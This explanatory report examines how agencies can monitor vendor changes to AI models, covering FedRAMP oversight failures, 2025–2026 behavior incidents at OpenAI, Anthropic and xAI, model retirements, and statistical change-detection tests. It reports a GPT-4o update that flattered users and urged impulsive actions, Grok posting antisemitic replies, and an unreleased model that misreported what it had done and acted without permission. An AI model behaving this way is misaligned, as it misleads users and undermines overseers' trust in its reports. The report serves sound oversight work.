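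Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that it had described the arrangement to the government. A spokesperson for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, at first could not find anyone who knew about it. The agency later acknowledged the practice and said escorted experts only gave guidance to authorized administrators. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, said, "I probably should have known about this."

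A month later, ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to DISA in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. Microsoft did not mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Sherman called this a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

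ProPublica reported in late July 2025 that Microsoft had also used China-based staff outside its military work, for a service called Government Community Cloud (GCC), whose customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Amazon and Oracle said they used no staff in China for federal customers, and Google said it had no escort program.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work within days of the first report, and said it was taking similar steps for GCC. ProPublica reported that in September the department banned cloud vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. Officials had a chance to act in 2024, when a former contractor complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress, but DISA's inspector general closed the case and referred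 it to management.

In March 2026 ProPublica published a second investigation, this time into how FedRAMP approved GCC High, a version of Office 365 for more sensitive data. The Justice Department authorized and deployed the product in early 2020. FedRAMP began its own review that April and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Reviewers suggested starting with just the email service. They spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but never received diagrams in the detail they wanted.

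Accounts differ on why. A former reviewer said two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP that they could not get complete information. Kratos said that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet and that Microsoft had submitted every required diagram. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed FedRAMP for setting no standard for the diagrams.

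FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Justice and Microsoft objected. Under a new director, FedRAMP restarted the review in 2024, but the new team got through only two of the product's many services. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It also wrote, "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." FedRAMP authorized the product on December 26, 2024, on condition of continued oversight, and attached a report for agencies on its deficiencies and unknown risks.

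Microsoft stands by the approval. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), its vice president for Office 365 engineering, described a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" and wrote that unresolved items under continued oversight are a normal part of FedRAMP authorizations. Microsoft also told ProPublica that it has met the conditions. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP has since strengthened its oversight.

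The GCC High dispute began over initial approval. It became a monitoring problem because agencies were using the product throughout those years, while reviewers still did not know how it protected the agencies' data.

### Which failures carry over to model updates

These cases involve four kinds of failure: evidence that comes from the vendor, agencies that assume someone else is checking, documents that omit how a service really runs, and approvals that are hard to withdraw. All four could recur when a vendor changes a model, though not all to the same degree.

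The vendor supplies most of the evidence in both settings. It writes the security plan, runs the scans and pays the assessor, and it would also write any notice about a new model. Only the vendor knows for certain when it changed the weights or the system prompt. But an agency can check a model's behavior by examining its output, whereas FedRAMP's reviewers could not have learned where Microsoft encrypted GCC High email by reading the email. The benefits agency can run the same 50 case files through its assistant in April and October and count the missing appeal deadlines each time. The vendor's control over evidence is therefore a larger problem for judging security than for judging behavior, provided that the agency runs its own tests.

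Agencies' habit of assuming that someone else is checking does more harm with AI models than with cloud services. The Defense Department officials who made that assumption about cloud services were partly right, because FedRAMP and their own department had examined them. An official who made the same assumption about appeal deadlines would be entirely wrong, because no one else tests the benefits agency's letters. FedRAMP's view of its own job makes the assumption even riskier. OMB wrote in 2024 that the program should be able to validate vendors' security claims, but GSA told ProPublica that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". GSA said its role is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves, but they can do that only if they read it.

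A security plan can omit important facts even if every sentence in it is true. Microsoft's passage about escorts may have been accurate as far as it went, but it left out the engineers' location, which officials would have objected to. The company also acknowledged that the plan it gave the Justice Department for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, though it said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020.

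The concern about foreign staff is specific to security, but vague plans are also a problem when a vendor changes the model. Suppose the benefits agency's vendor writes in its plan that "the service uses large language models hosted within the approved boundary". That sentence would stay true even if the vendor replaced the model, edited the prompts or reduced the model's precision, so an official could check the plan every month and never find an error.

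A document can also be wrong about how a system runs. According to CIGIE, the Commerce Department's inspector general found in 2019 that assessments wrongly listed standard security settings as in place in the Census Bureau's cloud. The equivalent for a model would be a plan that still listed the version tested in the spring after the vendor had replaced it. This kind of error is easier to prevent, because the agency can ask the vendor to confirm the current version and, if the version is pinned, check the name in its own settings.

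The more an agency's work depends on a product, the harder it is to withdraw the product's approval. Replacing an email and document system across the Justice Department would take years of planning. If the benefits assistant only drafts letters, staff can go back to writing them by hand or from templates, which is slower but loses no files. The agency can also take smaller steps, such as no longer using the assistant for denial letters, where leaving out a deadline does the most harm, or returning to an older version if the vendor still offers one.

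The agency has fewer of these options as it comes to depend on the assistant. If it cuts its drafting staff because the assistant saves time, or lets the model update case records directly, it will be in much the same position as FedRAMP was with GCC High. Before the agency reaches that point, an official should decide what would lead it to stop using the assistant.

### Automated evidence under 20x

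FedRAMP's answer to many of these problems is automation. Agencies had to gather and assess much of the monitoring data by hand, and they told GAO for its 2019 audit that monitoring should be automated to give them current information, according to GAO's later account. About four years after the audit, GSA still had not followed through on automating parts of the process, according to Potomac Officers Club, a trade site summarizing GAO's 2024 findings.

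GSA announced 20x in March 2025. According to GAO, the program requires cloud services to produce security metrics automatically and persistently so that software can review them. GSA also plans to require already authorized providers to convert their evidence to machine-readable form, and it expects agencies to move to 20x-based authorizations by September 2027.

This should help with unread reports. Software can keep checking reports every month while an agency reorganizes its staff, and it can compare this month's figures with last month's for every service the agency uses. It would also suit FedRAMP, which had only about two dozen employees left when ProPublica reported on GCC High. Evidence taken from running systems is also harder to leave vague than a written plan. Officials could have learned about the engineers in China from a routine report if the vendor had been required to list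 the country each maintenance request came from, but someone would first have had to decide to collect that information.

The same limit applies to a model's answers. If encryption fails on one of the benefits vendor's servers, an automated check could report it within hours. But if the vendor edits the system prompt to make letters shorter, every measure of encryption, patching and access stays the same. New weights probably wouldn't change those measures either, unless the vendor also changed the machines or accounts around the model. Checking every minute instead of every month would not help, because the checks don't measure the model's answers.

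FedRAMP could use the same automated reporting for model changes. A vendor could report the exact model version and a fingerprint of the system prompt, a short code computed from the prompt's text. The code would change whenever the text did, so the vendor would not have to reveal the prompt. It could do something similar for its safety filters and numerical settings. When a fingerprint changed, agency staff would know to pull a sample of letters and read them, though they could not tell from the fingerprint whether the edit fixed a typo or removed the appeal deadlines. The agency would still depend on the vendor to report honestly.

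## Vendor changes in 2025 that altered behavior

A vendor can report every change honestly and still not know how a change affected the model's answers. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had to explain why a service had started behaving badly. OpenAI had retrained its model, Anthropic had faults in its serving stack (the hardware and software that run a model), and xAI had mistakenly given its chatbot old instructions. Each product kept its name. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the companies, which had reputations to protect. However, all three admitted mistakes that outsiders could hardly have proved.

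### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

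Staff watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the sycophantic version for about five days. FedRAMP's rules would usually not require a vendor to report a prompt edit like the one made on Sunday night.

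The cause was the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. OpenAI combines several signals into the rating. For this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor answers that agree with the user, and it also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

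OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before release. It ran fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly dealt with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Expert testers also talked to it, and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

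The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but it had not told the expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. Managers chose to rely on good metrics despite a few people's unease. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

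The hard part of the missing test is thinking of it beforehand, since a crude version is simple to build. Staff at the benefits agency could ask the assistant how long a claimant has to appeal, then ask again with a wrong answer in the question ("she has 90 days, right?"), and count how often the reply changes.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little, and promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It seems to have kept that promise at least once. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a model planned for October 2026. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was not always honest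 about what it had done and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. An agency can't count on the same protection for appeal deadlines, because vendors are unlikely to block a launch over how a model handles them.

### Three faults in Anthropic's serving stack

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chips, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Each kind needs its own software, but Anthropic requires equivalent results from all of them. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. The table combines InfoQ's summary of Anthropic's technical report (*Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025), the symptoms listed by The Decoder (*Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*), and dates from Anthropic's status page (*Model output quality*, 2025).

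| Fault | What went wrong | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | An error in handling context windows (how much text a model can take in at once) sent some requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips caused errors as the model produced text, leaving odd characters or broken code | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
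| Word selection | A compiler bug made the servers pick worse words more often than they should have | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

The word-selection fault occurred in a step before the server picks each word, when it narrows the choice to the few that the model rates most likely. Anthropic's servers found those few with a fast approximate method, which sometimes went wrong because of a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip. The bug did not affect the model's weights.

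The routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. InfoQ gives no comparable figure for the other two faults. Over the whole month, the routing error affected what Anthropic called "a small percentage" of requests, and the share rose from August 29. Suppose 1% of requests were misrouted in early August and the benefits agency tested 20 letters. If the servers routed each request independently, the chance that the test included no misrouted request was 0.99^20, or about 82%. In the worst hour it was 0.84^20, or about 3%. A test that found no problem in early August could therefore have found one on August 31.

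Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem partly because misrouted requests did not always produce bad answers. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only the final result will miss an error that the model corrects along the way, but a user who watches it work may notice it.

By late August, developers were posting examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected Anthropic of limiting quality to save money or of quietly swapping models. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand. It found the reports hard to use because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

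Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search. Because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, engineers often could not see the answers people were complaining about. An agency would want the same rule for its claimants' files, but it can still help the vendor by keeping a set of invented cases to share with engineers without exposing anyone.

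Anthropic's explanation also changed during the investigation. On September 9 it announced two bugs and said both were fixed. Three days later it added an older model, Opus 3, to those affected, and its full report on September 17 described three bugs. An authorizing official who asked on September 9 what went wrong would have received an honest but incomplete answer.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and quality checks in more places, but some engineers thought it had drawn the wrong lesson. On the forum Hacker News, Mike Hearn objected that the basic problem was an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks that code returns the right result. His objection seems fair for the compiler bug, where engineers know exactly which words the server should have kept, but it is less clear for the routing error, which probably appeared only when the whole system was running.

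### Grok and the discarded instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions and told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated some of the software around the chatbot. The update brought back a set of instructions that the company had already discarded.

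The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed that morning. xAI disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update went live, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. Late that Friday xAI apologized and described its investigation in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system to prevent a repeat, and promised to publish the new system prompt.

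To find the cause, staff ran what engineers call ablations, which means taking out parts of the instructions and checking whether the behavior stops. They blamed three passages:

- Grok should not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep things engaging.

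Only the first instruction looks dangerous. The second would be ordinary in a customer-service manual and does little harm if the customers are polite, but on X it led Grok to match the tone of hateful threads. An official could therefore read and approve every line of a vendor's system prompt and still not know how the service would behave on the agency's own material. xAI described the tests it ran after the incident but did not describe any that it had run on the update beforehand.

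Czopek linked the behavior to the instructions from the holiday weekend, while xAI blamed older ones. Both sets encouraged political incorrectness, and both may have contributed. Either way, the cause was a few sentences of instructions, not new weights. FedRAMP's rules would not have helped much, because a provider can classify only the changes it knows about. xAI knew that it had updated code, which would probably count as routine, but did not know that the update had restored old instructions.

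On July 14, six days after xAI disabled the chatbot, the Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. The two sides had presumably settled most of the terms before the incident, and a department would use a different product for its own work than the chatbot that answers strangers on X. But the department could have learned little about the risk from the weights alone, since xAI had produced the behavior without changing them.

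### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic received another run of complaints in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, its programming assistant. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model. The changes did not affect customers who called the same models directly through the API.

The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, because long waits had made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much faster answers, and the company explained the decision to users in a dialog box. People soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, which suggests that telling customers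 about a change does not ensure that they will act on it. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

On March 26 Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed unit tests and both human and automated code reviews, so Hearn's remedy would not have been enough. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff who tried to reproduce it. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

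The third change closely resembles the benefits agency's problem. On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Staff then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the word limit on April 20.

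A letter that lists missing documents, states a payment and explains how to appeal will often exceed 100 words. The exception for tasks that need more detail might keep the deadline in most letters but not all. If Anthropic could miss the effect of one sentence on programming, the work it tests most, vendors are unlikely to notice the effect of a similar sentence on benefits letters.

Some of the best outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a user who analyzed 6,852 of her own saved Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls (steps in which the model runs a program or opens a file). According to InfoQ (2026), she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's report did not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it described closely matched those she found. The benefits agency could run a similar analysis if it kept every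 draft, since at 200 letters a day it would have about 4,000 after a month.

### What pinning would have prevented

The simplest remedy is to pin a model version so that the vendor cannot redirect the agency to a newer one. Pinning would have helped in one of the four cases.

| Incident | Would a pinned model have prevented it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes for software that used a dated version; no for people using ChatGPT | OpenAI changed the weights |
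| Claude, August–September 2025 | No | The faults were in the serving stack |
| Grok, July 2025 | No | xAI changed the instructions |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | No | Anthropic changed the product around the model |

Another precaution is for an agency to call the model through the API and write its own system prompt. This would have avoided both the Claude Code changes and an accident like Grok's. But the agency would have to build and maintain its own assistant, which a small office may not be able to do. It would also still have been exposed to the 2025 Claude faults, which affected the API as well as the chat product.

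People who work in a chat window usually have no version to pin, and the service behind the window can change more often than they realize. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Three of the services changed during the month:

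- Mistral's comments became three to four times longer and its stated confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale. To a user, the main visible sign was a renamed option, although Mistral had mentioned the migration in its release notes.
- Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data on six days, and wrote longer comments on those same days.
- Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral judgments on five days in one week. Anthropic's published system prompt did not change during that period, and the cause is unknown.

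The judgments stayed broadly stable, so these changes were less serious than Grok's. Vasilyev found the unusual Opus days by looking through the results, so that case is less certain than Mistral's. Still, a caseworker using any of these services would have been unlikely to notice a change without a statistical test.

Before these incidents, in 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved very differently in June than they had in March. Critics replied that the study partly confused a changed format with lost ability. For example, the newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the researchers counted the code as failing because it would not run with the marks left in. The critics were right about ability, but a new format can still cause problems. If the benefits agency's software looks for the appeal deadline on the last line of each draft,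 moving the deadline to the first line breaks the process.

### Missed fixes

A pinned model gets none of the vendor's later improvements to the weights. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it reduced errors in function calling, which lets a model use other software. A customer that stayed on the March version would have kept the higher error rate, but might reasonably have accepted it in return for behavior it had already tested.

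Google did not offer that choice. It redirected the March version's dated name to the May version and wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that "no action is required" from customers. Both versions were previews, which vendors generally treat as less stable than finished products, but an agency should still get a written commitment that a dated name will keep referring to the same model, because the date alone does not guarantee it.

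Missing the vendor's fixes also becomes riskier over time. A year after the agency pins its version, a new way of tricking models with hidden instructions may appear, and the vendor may train only its newer models to resist it. An official who keeps the old version because it writes reliable letters then has to accept a security risk that did not exist when the agency signed.

### Forced retirement

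Vendors eventually shut old models down. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available ones, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. The actual periods vary:

| Model and service | Notice given | Shutdown | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI's API | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 |
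| GPT-4.1, OpenAI's API | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's API | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's API | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GitHub Copilot | July 31, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 32 |

OpenAI gave about half its stated minimum notice for GPT-4.1 and does not explain why. Anthropic's notice periods have shortened from 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 to between 60 and 62 days in each of its five announcements in 2026.

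The 61 days would have given the benefits agency about 40 working days to test a replacement for Sonnet 4.5, adjust its own instructions and take the results to the authorizing official. Anthropic recommended Sonnet 5.5, which had come out two days before the notice. Unless its contract gave it earlier access, the agency would have started with no experience of the new model. Forty working days is still more than the 30 that FedRAMP requires before even a transformative change.

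Agencies that buy through another company may get less time before a model is removed. GitHub (2026) removed Sonnet 4.5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, a month before Anthropic announced the model's retirement. It also dropped Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has promised to keep until at least February 2027. Amazon's Bedrock also sets its own retirement dates for Claude models. Anthropic emails its API customers about a retirement but tells cloud platform customers to check the dates themselves.

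Vendors also tend to remove models from chat products before removing them from the API. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT use in February 2026 and let business customers keep it in custom assistants until April 3. The remaining dated API versions will stay available until January 2027.

The government can force a model switch faster than any vendor. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had until March 6, one week after the directive, to move them. GPT-4.1's information ended in May 2024, about a year earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Pinning a model version does not protect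 an agency from such a directive, and a week would hardly have been enough to test a replacement. If StateChat still uses GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, the department will have to switch again by January 14.

Pinning gives an agency time to compare the old model with its replacement, if it starts before the shutdown. Both vendors advise making this comparison, and OpenAI suggests running representative requests on both models before switching. Requests to the old model fail after the shutdown, so an agency that had not saved Sonnet 4.5's answers by November 30 can no longer generate them through Anthropic's API. OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation tool to shut down the same day, so an agency should keep its test cases and the answers in its own files.

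## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

An agency that pins its model and saves its test cases still won't know when the vendor changes the service without notice, but it can look for signs of a change in the output. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this, and the cheapest costs about 14 cents a year per model.

### Why comparing two answers doesn't work

Even an unchanged service varies from one run to the next, so an assistant given the same case file in April and October will almost always write two different letters. An agency that compared the letters and treated every mismatch as a model change would raise an alarm every day.

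The vendor's own labels are not much better. OpenAI's older API returns a code, the system_fingerprint, that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each response. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) analyzed 69,600 of these codes, collected over two months by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names. Even the most consistent name, a pinned version, returned 37 different codes, and the least consistent returned 223. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model developers and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

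Change detection compares two sets of outputs rather than two single answers. The customer collects one set when the official approves the service and another later, then asks whether the same service could plausibly have produced both. Suppose the assistant opened 14 of 20 letters with "Dear" in April. Chance easily explains a drop to 12 of 20 in October, but almost certainly doesn't explain a drop to 2.

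The null hypothesis is the assumption that the service has not changed. A test can reject it when the service is the same (a false alarm) or fail to reject it when the service is different (a missed change). The customer chooses the false-alarm rate in advance, often 1% or 5% per test. A lower rate means more missed changes, unless the customer pays to test more outputs.

### Log-probability tracking

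Some services return, along with each answer, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens (words or parts of words). These numbers are much more informative than the answer, which shows only the tokens the model picked.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these numbers. It works as follows:

1. Send the service a one-letter prompt, "x", and request a single token in reply.
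2. Record the log probabilities of the top candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Repeat this in two periods, with the same number of requests in each. If a candidate is missing from one response, give it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each candidate's log probability within each period.
5. Take the difference between the two averages for each candidate, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all candidates.

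The result is the test statistic, S. With n candidates whose averages are a₁ to aₙ in the earlier period and b₁ to bₙ in the later one:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here is an invented example with three candidates:

| Candidate token | April average | October average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| "The" | −1.5 | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| "X" | −3.0 | −3.4 | 0.4 |

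S is 0.6 / 3, or 0.2. A permutation test checks whether that is large relative to the service's normal fluctuations. The customer pools the April and October records, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and calculates S again. Each new group mixes the two periods, so any difference between the groups is due to chance. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and a customer who had chosen a 1% false-alarm rate would conclude that the service had changed. Noisier probabilities also produce larger values of S in the shuffles, so the threshold rises with the noise.

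The prompt "x" can reveal a change in a service that writes benefits letters, because most changes to a model alter all its weights a little, which slightly shifts the output probabilities even for irrelevant prompts. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They measured how often an altered model produced a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, where 50% is guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 91.5%, a quiz of 100 algebra questions 87.8%, and Model Equality Testing, which compares whole answers, 67.0%. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of additional training. It was hard to detect LoRA, a light form of retraining that changes the weights far less, with any of the three methods.

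The methods differ even more in cost. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra quiz. Log-probability tracking needs only one tiny request an hour.

### What hourly monitoring found

The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means a typical candidate's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule would not have flagged the invented change above.

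They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two were probably duplicates, since the same models changed on both their free and paid endpoints.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models, so the rate of change per endpoint is a fairer comparison. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 changes in 11.3 years of observation, summed across their endpoints, or about one every four years per endpoint. The other seven providers, which mostly host open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one a year. Downloadable weights evidently don't guarantee a stable service, because the host still chooses the software, chips and numerical precision.

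OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no changes. One was the pinned gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 different configuration codes in two months. The two studies covered different periods, but their results suggest that many of the configuration changes behind those codes barely affect the output.

In most cases, the researchers could not establish what had happened. In June and July 2025 they asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A federal agency might get a fuller answer, particularly if its contract required one.

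### Comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing needs no probabilities, only ordinary answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave a service 25 prompts, collected about 10 answers to each, and did the same with a reference model. They then measured how similar the answers were by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token. The distance between the two sets is:

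distance = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If nothing has changed, answers from different sets are as alike as answers from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. A permutation test again shows how large the distance could be by chance.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test caught a typical alteration, such as coarser rounding or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision, from 32 bits per number to 16. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to audit 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another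 company's model.

An agency that uses a closed model has no published weights to compare with, so it has to compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. It can use its own prompts, and fifty invented case files would test the assistant much more realistically than the letter "x".

Even with realistic prompts, the distance can be misleading. "You have 60 days to appeal" and "You have 30 days to appeal" match at five of six words, so the method treats them as nearly identical. If the assistant starts writing "Please note that you have 60 days to appeal", every word shifts three places and nothing matches, although the letter is still correct. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between distance and accuracy on programming tasks, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

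If an assistant also opens files or searches the rules, an agency could compare its choice of tools instead of its words. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the same kind of distance for this, counting two responses as a match only if the agent chose the same option in the same situation.

### A cheaper test without probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gets most of the sensitivity of log-probability tracking from output tokens alone. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more candidate tokens are almost tied as the most likely.

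At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely token, so most prompts return the same token every time. With a border input, the top tokens are nearly tied, so tiny rounding differences determine which one the model returns, and the reply varies. If the vendor changes the weights even slightly, the tie usually breaks and the model returns the same token every time. The researchers proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes almost impossible to detect with an ordinary prompt, while a border input becomes increasingly sensitive to nearly all such changes.

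To find border inputs, the customer sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one reply. The customer then samples each one 50 times as a reference, and later checks whether the same tokens still appear. Suppose k tokens are tied and equally likely, and the customer takes n₁ reference samples and n₂ later ones. If any token that appears in one set but not the other triggers an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is at most:

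k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and 3 later ones, the chance of a false alarm is about 25%, because three flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in four. Ten later samples would reduce it to about 0.2%. Missed changes are much less of a problem. If the tie breaks completely, the customer misses the change only if all 50 reference samples happened to show the winning token, a chance of about one in a quadrillion. In practice, the researchers used five border inputs with three later samples each, and averaged the differences in token frequencies instead of reacting to a single missing token.

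On altered versions of nine open-weight models, the method scored 90% on the measure described above, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The closest rival that used only output tokens scored 88% and cost $67. The researchers also found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tested.

They then monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of them: on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. A customer who read the changelog would have known about this change, but the match is good evidence that the method detects real changes.

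### False alarms over a year

An agency that tests every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it should expect about 88 alarms a year even if the model never changes, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm over the year by the number of tests. With hourly tests, keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year at or below 5% means setting the threshold for each test at 0.05 / 8,760, or about 0.00057%.

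| Schedule | Tests a year | False-alarm rate per test | Expected false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, uncorrected | 8,760 | 1% | 88 |
| Daily, uncorrected | 365 | 1% | 3.7 |
| Hourly, corrected | 8,760 | 0.00057% | 0.05 |
| Daily, corrected | 365 | 0.0137% | 0.05 |

The correction largely determines whether an alarm is worth investigating. The 189-endpoint study found about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If an hourly test caught all of them, about 1 alarm in 100 would be real without the correction, compared with about 19 in 20 with it.

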